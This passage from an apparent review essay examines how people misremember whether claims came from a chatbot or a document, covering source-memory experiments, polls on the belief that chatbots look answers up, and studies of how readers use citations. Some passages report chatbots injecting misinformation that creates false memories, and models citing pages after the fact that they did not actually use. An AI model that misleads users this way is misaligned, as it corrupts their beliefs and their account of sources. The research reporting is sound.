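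Consistency may still be useful advice for people who must later say what AI contributed. But users of research tools often do the opposite, because when they take notes from an AI answer, they usually put the model's claims into their own words. If the result carries over to note-taking, they may later remember some of those claims as their own conclusions.

### Memory, guessing and style

Zindulka and colleagues also used the tree model to separate memory from guessing. Participants recognised 86% of the sentences from the first session. When they recognised one, they remembered who had written it 62% of the time, but who had supplied the idea only 39%. When they had forgotten the source, they guessed "AI" for 43% of ideas and 60% of sentences, so they tended to claim ideas for themselves and credit sentences to the chatbot. The researchers suggest this happens because a bare idea feels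 like one's own thought, while a fluent sentence sounds like a chatbot wrote it.

These estimates are averages over all four combinations. The researchers first tried to model the answers about the idea and the sentence together, but that model could not reproduce how closely the two were linked, so they fitted ideas and sentences separately. Such a link would be expected if participants inferred one answer from the other. The 43% may therefore combine a much stronger tendency to claim ideas in sentences that participants had written themselves with a weaker one for the chatbot's sentences.

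The 62% probably also includes some sources that participants inferred from the text rather than remembered. When asked about their strategies, 58.2% of participants mentioned writing style, including tone, grammar and whether the spelling was British or American. Such features may make a chatbot's sentences recognizable, whereas Metzger and colleagues paired statements with sites at random, so the wording in their experiment gave no clue to the source.

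Zindulka and colleagues reply that people usually detect AI text with only 50 to 55% accuracy, whereas these participants correctly identified the source of 79 to 92% of the sentences they recognised. This is a fair argument that memory played a large part. But people in those detection studies were generally judging strangers' writing, and it must be easier to notice that a sentence doesn't sound like one's own. The tree model has no separate branch for this, so it counts successful inference from style as memory.

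Some participants also remembered work they had never done. Participants said they had worked on 39% of the new sentences about problems from the first session, even though each of these sentences contained an invented name, such as "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp" in a proposal to clean the oceans. For new sentences about problems they had never seen, the figure was 18%. The familiar topics apparently made the new sentences seem familiar.

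### Confidence about sources

Participants were overconfident in their answers. After each answer about a source, they rated their confidence from 0 ("Very unsure") to 100 ("Very sure"), and their ratings averaged 81 for ideas and 84 for sentences.

Confidence fell only slightly when AI was involved. For ideas, it averaged 85.2 when participants had done everything themselves and 80.0 when they had written up the chatbot's idea. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 37.7% between the same two conditions. Participants rated how sure they felt, not the probability that they were right, so one can't simply subtract accuracy from confidence. But they felt almost as sure about the chatbot's ideas in their own words as about their own ideas in the chatbot's words (80.3), and they were right far more often about their own ideas.

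Participants' confidence in an individual answer only weakly predicted whether it was right. The correlation was 0.12 for ideas and 0.22 for sentences, where 1 would be a perfect match. When participants had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, the correlation was −0.09, so more confident answers were slightly more likely to be wrong.

At the end, participants estimated what share of the sources they had got right. On average, their estimates were 1.12 times their actual scores for ideas and 1.06 times for sentences, so someone who scored 50% for ideas would typically have guessed 56%. The scores also gave credit for rejecting sentences from outside the first session, so they did not measure exactly what participants were estimating. Participants were also poor at judging whether they personally had done well. Their estimates for ideas had no significant correlation with their scores,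 and the correlation for sentences was only 0.25.

A person who has to declare their use of AI afterwards may therefore give a false account in good faith. Zindulka and colleagues note that academic journals may ask for such declarations about manuscripts drafted before the rules existed. Unlike participants in the experiment, real users can often consult their chat history, which should be much safer than relying on how certain they feel.

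### Not noticing and forgetting

Zindulka and colleagues' experiment is evidence of forgetting, because participants had to copy the chatbot's text themselves and so must have noticed where it came from. König and colleagues' experiment is mainly evidence of not noticing, because the note was brief and the question followed soon after it. Metzger and colleagues' results fit either explanation, though participants had almost no memory of any website, which makes not noticing more likely.

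Some of König and colleagues' readers might have noticed a more prominent note, but Zindulka and colleagues' participants already knew the information it would have contained. They needed something to consult a week later, such as a record of the conversation or a tool that colour-codes AI contributions in the finished document.

An experiment could measure both how many readers never register a source and how many register it but later forget, by testing source knowledge at two times. Suppose 40 of 100 readers can say where a passage came from as soon as they finish it, and 10 of another 100 can do so a week later. Then roughly 60 in every 100 never registered the source, and another 30 registered it and then forgot. The two groups must be different people, because being asked about sources shows readers that sources matter and may make them remember.

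### Chatbot text remembered as part of a document

Researchers have also tested whether people confuse what a chatbot told them with something they read or saw elsewhere. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article to read. Some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and in some conditions the summary or chatbot included false information. Afterwards, participants said which points had appeared in the original article. The included misinformation increased false memories.

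Among studies of AI and memory, this experiment is particularly relevant to users mistaking generated text for a source. A participant who says that a false point was in the article has attributed a language model's text to a human-written document. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes as limitations that participants were tested immediately and had no personal stake in the subject. They also had only one article, whereas people outside the laboratory can compare sources.

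The effect can last at least a week. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), participants watched a video of a robbery and then answered questions about it. In one condition, a chatbot asked misleading questions and confirmed wrong answers, such as that the robbers had arrived by car. These participants' responses contained the false details 36.4% of the time immediately afterwards and 36.8% a week later. The immediate rate was 21.6% with a misleading questionnaire and 26.8% with a chatbot that followed a fixed script.

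The generative chatbot may have been more effective because of the confirmation, as the researchers suggest. But people who say the robbers came by car may believe the chatbot without remembering seeing a car. Researchers could check by asking participants where each detail came from, the question that protected Lindsay and Johnson's witnesses.

### What no experiment has tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people remember which parts of a single AI answer were retrieved and which were generated. In Metzger and colleagues' study, each statement belonged to a single website. Zindulka and colleagues asked people to tell their own work from a chatbot's, and the chatbot had no documents to retrieve. Pataranutaporn and colleagues come closer, but their participants read the article separately before they saw the AI text. Users of a research tool may see a document only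 through the AI's answer.

Results may be worse for a single answer than Zindulka and colleagues found, because their participants could use memories of the effort of thinking or writing as a clue, which someone who only reads an answer can't do. Zindulka and colleagues say document search still needs testing, and they expect it to be harder to remember because the tool removes the page-by-page visits that normally make each source distinctive.

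Metzger and colleagues' near-zero figures may better reflect what happens when people skim an answer for a fact. They are probably too low for someone who opens the cited pages and looks for the relevant lines, as a lawyer or a careful student would, but nobody has measured how much that helps.

It is also unclear how long people remember that an item carried an AI label. Grubbs (2025), in *The influence of incorrectly labelled AI-generated images on subjective feelings of truth*, ran three experiments with statements beside images labelled "AI-generated", but these concerned belief in the statements and memory for them, which may well outlast memory for the label. König and colleagues tested a note after a few minutes, and Zindulka and colleagues tested unlabelled joint work after a week. Their materials and tasks differed too much to combine the two results into a forgetting curve. Researchers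 would need to test the same labelled text with the same question at several delays, and check that readers had noticed the label.

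## The belief that chatbots look answers up

Some users wrongly credit a chatbot's text to a document because they believe that chatbots find every answer in existing text, such as the web or a database. This isn't a memory error, because these users never thought of any sentence as the model's own. Some lawyers who cited nonexistent cases have explained that they thought a chatbot was a search engine.

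### Telling misbelief from forgetting

Suppose the tool in the bat example had marked its sentence on echolocation "written from training, not from a document". A week later, two readers tell a colleague that the tool found the sentence in a document. One understood the mark but has forgotten it. The other thinks the tool looks everything up, and assumed that "training" was the name of a database.

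One reader may forget that a sentence came from a chatbot, while another may believe the chatbot looked it up in a database. Both would misreport generated text as retrieved text. A saved copy of the answer would remind the first reader where the sentence came from, but the second would still believe it came from a database.

Researchers could tell these readers apart by asking a general question about the tool before anyone reads the answer, then running the two-stage test that separates not noticing from forgetting. The table shows the responses expected from each type of reader, and from a reader who overlooked the mark.

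| Reader | Before reading: could the tool answer without looking anything up? | Right after reading: where did the sentence come from? | A week later: where did it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the tool looks everything up | No | A document or database | A document or database |
| Overlooks the mark | Yes | A guess | A guess |
| Notices the mark, then forgets it | Yes | The model | A guess |

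The general question is needed to tell people who believe chatbots look answers up from people who are guessing, because guessers will often give the believers' answer, "a document". It should come some days before the reading, among questions on other subjects, so that it doesn't draw attention to the mark. If it came right after the reading, some believers might answer correctly because they had just learned from the mark how the tool works.

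The general question also has to rule out real searching, or a "no" might just describe a tool that always searches. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) includes a multiple-choice question that does this by describing a chatbot that cannot search the web or use other lookup tools but gives a correct answer. The right choice is that the model generated the answer from patterns in its training and looked nothing up. Two of the three wrong choices describe a lookup, one in a database of facts and the other in a list of stored questions and answers. In the third, the model applies facts and rules it has memorised. Someone who picks the third doesn't necessarily believe the model looks answers up, so researchers should count how many people choose each wrong answer, not just how many answer wrongly.

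Lincroft and colleagues asked 61 people with no formal background in AI this question after each had used one of two interactive tutorials on language models. Those who used the researchers' own tutorial did better than chance, but worse than on most other topics. The researchers did not test anyone beforehand, so the result doesn't show how much either tutorial changed people's beliefs.

### The Searchlight poll

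The best-known figures on this belief come from an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research. The pollsters weighted the answers to represent the country, and the margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one.

*How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on the education researcher Punya Mishra's blog, analyses published poll data. Asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, 45% of respondents chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the answer the post treats as correct, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Another 21% thought the AI follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

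Regular users of AI did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing word prediction. They were also no more likely to know that AI can make things up (49% of users knew this, compared with 52% of non-users). Using a chatbot evidently doesn't teach people much about how it works, perhaps because a correct answer looks the same whether the tool retrieved it or generated it.

A related question was how AI systems learn to write. The most accurate answer, chosen by 39% of respondents, was that they read huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written rules, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. A chatbot could look up typed-in answers, so this last belief is consistent with the belief that chatbots look answers up, although the post doesn't say whether the same respondents held both.

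### How far to trust the 45%

A multiple-choice question can lead people to report a belief they didn't hold before they were asked. The four shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "don't know". Respondents who had never thought about how chatbots work would have picked whatever sounded sensible, such as looking answers up, which computers are well known for doing. "Guessing" may also have seemed an odd word for a product that is often right.

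Random ticking cannot explain the result, however. People who ticked at random would have spread evenly over the four answers, and only 6% of the sample chose the human writer, so at most 24% ticked at random. Subtracting six points from each answer still leaves 39% for the database, against 22% for word prediction and 15% for the script.

People without a view may still lean towards the most familiar answer on a list, so open-ended questions are a useful check. *AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (2026) reports that 21.5% of open-ended answers described ChatGPT as searching the internet or a database. Most teachers gave vague answers that largely restated the question, such as that ChatGPT produces text according to instructions. Some of them may also believe that it looks answers up, so the true share among these teachers could be higher. The gap between 21.5%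 and 45% might come from the form of the question or from differences between Indonesian teachers and American adults.

Interviewees also mention searching without being asked about it. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 chatbot users and collected drawings of how ChatGPT produces a response. Eight described what the researchers call a "super searcher", which picks out keywords, searches the internet or a database for them, and combines what it finds. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a model that generates one word after another. Four others saw the process as something like magic. One of them called it a black box and added, "I never thought about that before."

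For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Eight compared chatbots to search engines that collect and rephrase text from the web, and four thought the systems search their own databases. The researchers chose participants for variety, so the figure of 12 out of 18 doesn't show how common the belief is among the public. But the participants described chatbots this way without being offered "looking up" as an option.

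The 45% is probably the share of Americans who settle on lookup when they have to answer. Some of them will have no firm belief, like the interviewee who had never thought about it. They could still misreport their source, because a colleague who asks "Where did you get that?" also makes them come up with an explanation. But they should be easier to correct than people who have long been sure that chatbots search.

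Another objection is that many chatbots now do search. Someone who has watched ChatGPT fetch web pages could reasonably choose "looking up" over "guessing". *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of people using Microsoft's Copilot, found that the most common belief was that it ran a web search on their prompt and summarised the results. The researchers call this "surprisingly close" to how Copilot works. The poll also made people choose between looking up and predicting words, although a tool with retrieval does both. Even experts might hesitate over the "correct" answer, since *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists the idea that these models are "just autocomplete" as a misconception.

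This objection is a fair criticism of the poll's wording, but it doesn't fully account for the belief. The poll's option, "the exact answer in a database", is wrong even for a tool that searches, because the model still composes the reply. Zhang and colleagues found the "super searcher" belief in 2023, when ChatGPT normally answered without searching. As more tools search, people who believe that chatbots look answers up will be right more often, but they will still be wrong about the sentences the model adds from its parametric memory. A better poll question would ask whether a chatbot looks up *everything* it writes.

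People can know that chatbots make mistakes and still believe they look answers up. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans in which 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Someone who believes chatbots look answers up can blame a mistake on a bad source. Five of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed worried about influences such as blogs, the chatbot's programmers or the "dark web". A standard warning that AI can make mistakes may therefore do little to change how users think the tool works.

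### Holding both ideas at once

Even people who can describe word prediction may fall back on the idea of a database when explaining a particular answer. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 regular chatbot users before and after they did four search tasks while thinking aloud. The researchers recruited participants from their own network. Most worked in or studied design or computer science, and on average participants rated their technical knowledge at about 8 out of 10.

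Most of the 16 participants knew that chatbots use a statistical model trained on a large body of text. But they often mentioned a database that the system "searched" or "filtered", especially when they talked about a single search. One participant had heard that ChatGPT calculates which word is likely to come next, but then said that the system takes the question, finds "some corresponding resources in this database" and tries to assemble a response. Eleven participants were unclear about how the data, the model and their question combined to produce an answer.

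This makes the misbelief harder to test for, because such a user would answer the general question correctly and still treat a particular sentence as if the tool had looked it up. Researchers would also need to ask about the answer itself, such as whether the marked sentence could have appeared if the tool had found no documents. The problem should be at least as common among the general public, who mostly know less about computing than these participants.

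### What a more transparent interface changed

Degachi and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could teach people how it works by showing more of its process. They built four versions of a chatbot that searched the web and passed what it found to a GPT-4 model. The first showed only the answer. The second added links to sources, and the third also showed the search query the system had written from the user's question. The fourth added a yes/no line headed "Is response in source documents?"

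Participants noticed the links most, liked them, and often opened them to check an answer or read further. But most participants did not infer from the links that the chatbot had searched online. The three who did already knew more about these systems, including that some could search. Two participants got the idea that the chatbot had searched from seeing the query and the links together. One of them reasoned that it had perhaps used the query and returned some of the top Google results. Others used the displayed queries to continue the search in an ordinary search engine.

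Average satisfaction fell from 5.00 on a seven-point scale with the bare answer to 3.38 with links and queries, then partly recovered when the yes/no line was added. Degachi and colleagues suggest that transparency may make users more aware of a system's errors and limits. But everyone used the four versions in the same order, so they may simply have become tired or more critical. Several did grow more suspicious after a bad answer or an irrelevant link. Because the study had only 16 participants and a fixed order, it gives better evidence about how they interpreted the links than about how much each addition helped.

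### Beliefs about particular tools

Users may also think different chatbots work differently. In *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through most of a hotel booking with both Gemini and ChatGPT, then draw where their information went. All 21 pictured ChatGPT as an agent that passes requests straight to the booking service, Expedia. Only nine pictured Gemini this way. The other 12 gave Google a part, either as a separate company behind Gemini or as the same thing as Gemini.

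The study was about privacy, and the hotel listings did come from outside the model, so participants who described Gemini fetching data from Google were not making the mistake that the Searchlight poll measured. But the results suggest that people use what they know about a company to infer what its chatbot does. Someone might assume that Gemini searches because Google does, but not assume the same of another tool. A question about "AI" in general would not detect that difference.

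Users who correctly think that a tool searches can still overestimate what it does with the results. For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI) interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. Interviewees shared their screens, showed how they used chatbots, and went through some of their past conversations. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information stored by humans. Interviewees often assumed that a chatbot had "read" and "understood" the pages it linked to, although ChatGPT, at least, usually works from short snippets. CNTI gives no figures because its interviews cannot show how common these views are.

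### Taking retrieved text for invention

Users can also make the opposite error and think that a chatbot invented something it retrieved. They might then ignore a real source or fail to credit it. The closest evidence comes from Degachi and colleagues, whose chatbot had searched the web. Some participants had previously seen chatbots produce fake links or add sources after writing an answer, and they were unsure what this chatbot's links were for. Their uncertainty was reasonable given that experience, but it falls short of a firm belief that the links were invented.

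Accurate knowledge can also go out of date. A few participants knew that most chatbots at the time could not go online, and someone who still believes this would misjudge many current tools. Lessons about language models could lead to the same mistake. Lincroft and colleagues point out that after studying a model on its own, people return to an app that may add retrieval. If they have learned that the model looks nothing up, they may assume the same of the app. Nobody seems to have measured how often users make this error, but researchers could do so by including a sentence copied from a fetched page in an answer and asking readers whether that sentence existed before they asked their question.

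## What readers take a citation to mean

Many AI research tools put links beside their sentences, which looks like a simple remedy for confusion about origin. In the bat example, readers who see a link to the survey after the sentence on sixty summer nights should know that the sentence came from the survey. If another sentence has no link, they should know that the model added it. This works only if readers do four things:

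1. They notice the citation.
2. They take it to mark where that particular sentence came from.
3. They check it when it matters.
4. They remember it afterwards.

Someone who has to say a week later where a claim came from depends on all four steps, and the losses at each one add up. If 70% of readers managed each step, and success at one had no bearing on the others, 24% would manage all four (0.7^4). The true share might be higher, because someone who opens a page is probably more likely to remember it. Readers who never repeat a claim don't need to remember its source, and nobody would need to check citations if they were all accurate.

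### Noticing citations

Most of the evidence that readers notice citations comes from experiments on trust. In the largest, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 American adults saw nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The text of each answer was the same for everyone. Some participants saw it as an AI answer without references, others as an AI answer with clickable references, and a third group as an ordinary search result with a statement that AI had not created it. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

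Participants trusted the ordinary search result slightly more, by 0.04 points, than the same text presented as an AI answer, but this difference did not hold in one of the researchers' robustness checks. References raised trust in the AI answer by 0.09 points, which is also a small effect.

Li and Aral also made faulty versions of seven of the answers. In five they replaced one reference with a broken link, and in two with a working link to an irrelevant page. The faulty reference lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are wrong or invented, but their design supports only the narrower conclusion that readers don't react to one bad link when any other references in the answer are unchanged.

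Another group saw the answers with coloured highlighting, which lowered trust by 0.16 points. Li and Aral told participants that green meant Google Search had found similar content, and orange that it had found different content or nothing relevant. The colours therefore showed whether web content supported a statement, although Li and Aral describe them as showing the AI's confidence in its own conclusions. The paper also states that highlighting reduces trust whether confidence is high or low, but every highlighted version contained orange, and green alone might have raised trust. A company trying to maximise trust would still keep the links and drop the colours, even though the colours gave readers more information about which statements to doubt.

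In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some, the citations led to relevant pages, and for others, they led to pages drawn at random from earlier participants' citations. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address.

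Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, with no significant difference between one and five. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust. In their regression, trust was 0.39 points higher with relevant citations than with none, and 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. At face value, this puts trust about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. They did not test that difference separately, and because the ratings varied so much, it may well be due to chance.

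The lower trust in random citations is also hard to explain. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers, about one in ten, and until then a random citation looked the same as a relevant one. The answers with random citations that they checked averaged 7.55 for trust, about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Since they checked only about one answer in ten, that would account for roughly 0.06 of the 0.27-point difference in trust. The rest may reflect differences between the two groups of people or between the questions they asked.

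People who checked citations tended to trust the answers less, and when they checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers with no citations. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them, so they interpret checking as a sign of doubt. But checking could also cause doubt, since someone who finds an irrelevant citation has good reason to trust the answer less. The correlation can't show whether doubt led people to check or checking led them to doubt.

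How much readers trust a sentence doesn't show where they think it came from. They can trust the sentence on echolocation, for example, while knowing that the model wrote it from memory. Neither Li and Aral nor Ding and colleagues asked participants where any sentence came from. Citations did change the ratings, so at least some participants noticed them. Participants in Li and Aral's references group also spent about six seconds longer on each answer than those who saw the AI answer without references. The extra time was greatest on the first three answers and then shrank.

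To know where each sentence came from, readers must notice which sentences have no citation. No experiment seems to have tested whether they do. König and colleagues' readers often missed a whole sentence directly below the text, so a missing citation number in the middle of a paragraph is probably easy to overlook. The citations around it may make it harder to spot. Allaham and Diakopoulos found an average of nine citations in responses that had any in the text.

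### Origin, agreement or reputation

A reader who notices a link may think the sentence came from that page. They may instead think only that the page agrees with the sentence, or that a reputable site supports the whole answer, and neither of these is a belief about where the sentence came from.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its replies were a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answer, two of them because of the sources. One said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Three others, all with technical knowledge of language models, firmly rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it had arrived at an answer.

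Other readers infer less. Most participants in Degachi and colleagues' study saw the links but did not conclude that the chatbot had searched the web. In *Who says that's true?*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari followed 30 people who used both Google and a chatbot to answer everyday questions about science, health and food. With the chatbot, many checked whether it had accurately represented the sources it showed them. Many also accepted a familiar website name without asking who was behind the information, and almost nobody asked the chatbot why it had chosen those sources.

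The way a tool arranges its citations can also make the first reading impossible. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools of their choice for their own work. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than they referred to in the text, and a page that appears only in the list isn't tied to any particular sentence. ChatGPT's format also varied. Some replies had both in-text references and a list, while others had only one of these, only links, or nothing, so a reader used to one format may misread another.

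In two of the main experiments, even the relevant citations were to pages that had played no part in producing the answer, and participants had no way to find that out. Ding and colleagues had ChatGPT write each answer first, then searched Google for pages relevant to it and attached the top results. In the larger experiment that followed their think-aloud sessions, Kim and colleagues took the answers from ChatGPT and the sources from Perplexity. A citation can therefore raise trust when the cited page supports the answer but the answer did not come from it. Li and Aral, by contrast, used the references that Google itself had supplied.

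### Sources and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues' larger experiment seems at first to contradict the experiments on trust. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Half the replies included three clickable sources, and half included an explanation. All the sources were real and relevant, and most of their content appeared accurate. The researchers let participants open the sources but asked them not to search the web.

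The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's reply | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Sources made participants less likely to follow a wrong answer and, at least when there was no explanation, more likely to follow a right one. Without sources, participants agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions most people get wrong. Li and Aral, by contrast, found that references raised trust even when one was faulty.

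One difference is that when Theta was wrong, its sources usually held the correct information, so anyone who opened them could find the mistake. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with its sources. Readers could not use Li and Aral's broken and irrelevant links to find mistakes. Li and Aral also left the text of the answer unchanged, so a bad link did not mean the answer was wrong.

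The studies also measured different things. Li and Aral, like Ding and colleagues, asked people what they thought of an answer, while Kim and colleagues mainly recorded whether people acted on it. When Kim and colleagues did ask for opinions, their results resembled those of the other two studies. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised participants' rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Participants' confidence in their own answers also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43.

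Both sets of results make sense if sources make an answer look better to most people and let the minority who open them catch errors. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time and followed the wrong answer the other 63%. Those who had sources but didn't open them answered correctly 24.2% of the time, and those who had no sources did so 19.5% of the time. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people clicked more.

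None of this shows whether participants knew where Theta's answers came from. Opening the sources could even have misled them, because someone who found that a page confirmed Theta's answer would naturally conclude that Theta had got the answer from that page. That was false throughout the experiment. Opening a page can rule it out as the source of a claim, but can't confirm that the claim came from it.

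### How often readers check

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. They assigned people to learn about a topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot or ordinary search links, and then to write advice about it. The chatbot users reported shallower knowledge, even when the underlying facts were identical. They also wrote shorter advice with fewer facts, according to Price (2025) in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*. The results were the same in an experiment where ChatGPT supplied links to its original sources. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants in that experiment opened any link.

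Pew Research Center studied the everyday browsing data of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that users of each one hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time, with the highest rates among ChatGPT users.

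| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations; 42% of people at least once |
| Kim and colleagues | Opening a source | 26% of answers with sources; 39% of people at least once |
| Melumad and Yun | Opening any link | About 25% of people |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | Clicking a reference in ChatGPT | About 12% |
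| Pew, as reported by Slashdot | Clicking a source in Google's AI summary | 1% of visits |

These rates are not directly comparable. Moving the mouse over a number takes less effort than opening a page, and a person who sees many answers has more chances to check at least once. Pew's 1% must also include many searches in which nobody had reason to check. In a laboratory, being watched may increase checking. Participants clicked sources 64% of the time in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud sessions and 26% of the time in their online experiment. But PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that Melumad and Yun paid participants regardless of how good their advice was, so they had little reason to make an effort.

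Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened sources no more often for wrong answers than for right ones, which makes rare checking more harmful. They opened sources for 27.9% of wrong answers and 28.2% of right ones when there was no explanation, and for 22.1% and 25.0% when there was one. Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in checking between political, factual and complex questions.

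Differences between readers mattered much more. Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 (15%) opened at least one every time they could. Those 45 accounted for 57% of the answers for which anyone opened a source.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found the same split among 199 people who answered six factual questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, and less on the answer itself. Some checked every time because they wrongly believed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, and others never checked.

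Participants who consulted a second AI source tended to get more answers right, while those who used ordinary web search did not. Consulting a second AI source may help accuracy, but it could worsen confusion about where a claim comes from, because someone who confirms a chatbot's claim with another chatbot has read it in two generated answers and may not have seen a document.

The stakes in these experiments were low. Yazan and colleagues paid £0.10 per question, and nobody's job or health depended on the answers. People might check more when a mistake would have consequences for them. Visani Scozzi and colleagues' 16 researchers were closer to that situation, because they were working on tasks they had already planned for their own research. They did not know beforehand that the study was about verification, and they sometimes accepted the tool's output without verifying it. None of those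 who used Gemini tried its "double-check" function. When the researchers did check, they found some answers that were unfaithful to their sources or unclear about which sources the tool had used. The study was too small to show how often academics check, but it suggests that both motivation and the difficulty of checking are part of the problem.

Readers also can't realistically check every citation. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study took 2.11 minutes per question when they opened at least one of the three sources, and 1.08 minutes when they opened none. If one of an answer's nine citations is bad, a reader who checks one at random has an 11% chance of finding it. Readers could do better by checking the claims that seem least likely or matter most to them, though they would still miss an invented claim that sounds plausible.

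### Remembering citations

No experiment appears to have tested whether people remember which page a cited claim came from some time after reading an AI answer. In related work by Metzger and colleagues, participants remembered very little about which website had shown them a statement, even though each site had filled its own screenshot. A small link at the end of a sentence gives readers much less to remember.

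Readers often never learn the source's name. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, citations appeared only as bracketed numbers unless participants moved the mouse over them. Participants didn't do this for about nine answers in ten, so all they could have remembered was that those answers had a citation. Tools that show the site's name beside the sentence avoid this problem, but readers still have to connect the name with the claim and remember both.

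Citations could even make readers worse at judging later where a sentence came from. A reader who remembers only that an answer was full of links has good reason to guess "document" for any sentence in it, including those the AI generated without a source. In the tree model, this would raise *a* (guessing "document") without raising *d* (remembering the source). The reader would be right more often about the retrieved sentences but wrong more often about the others.

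Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same answer, in which some sentences come from documents and others from the model's memory. Only one group would see citations, placed on the sentences from documents. A week later, both groups would say where each sentence came from. If citations help people remember where sentences came from, the group that saw them should be better at identifying both kinds. If citations only encourage people to guess "document", that group should do better on the sentences from documents and worse on the model's own.

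## When the tool misstates where a claim came from

A model can write a claim from its parametric memory and then cite a page that agrees with it. A reader who opens the page, finds the claim there, and remembers the page a week later can still be wrong about where the claim came from, because the model didn't get it from that page.

### Citing a page after the fact

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term post-rationalisation for when a model cites a document just because it agrees with an answer the model already had. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the tool fetches one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already knows the answer may cite the first document without having used it. The reader can't tell this from a faithful citation, which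 points to a passage the model actually used. If the model only looks for the word "Berlin", it may also cite the nightlife document, which doesn't support the claim.

Some tools cannot cite faithfully because they write the whole answer first and then search for pages to go with it. Ding and colleagues used this method in their experiment on trust. A model that writes its answer and citations together, with the documents in its input, may cite faithfully, but this is not guaranteed.

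Wallat and colleagues tested a model of the second kind, Cohere's Command R+. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each and noted which statements it cited. These were mostly short phrases, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added each phrase, without any context, to the end of a different document and asked the same question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

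A bare phrase is not evidence, so the model must choose citations partly by matching words. But the test doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The passage that first supported the statement could still be among the documents, so the model may have read the answer there and cited the altered document as well. The test therefore doesn't fully support Wallat and colleagues' conclusion that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised. They also designed the test to provoke the error, so the figure is a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary use.

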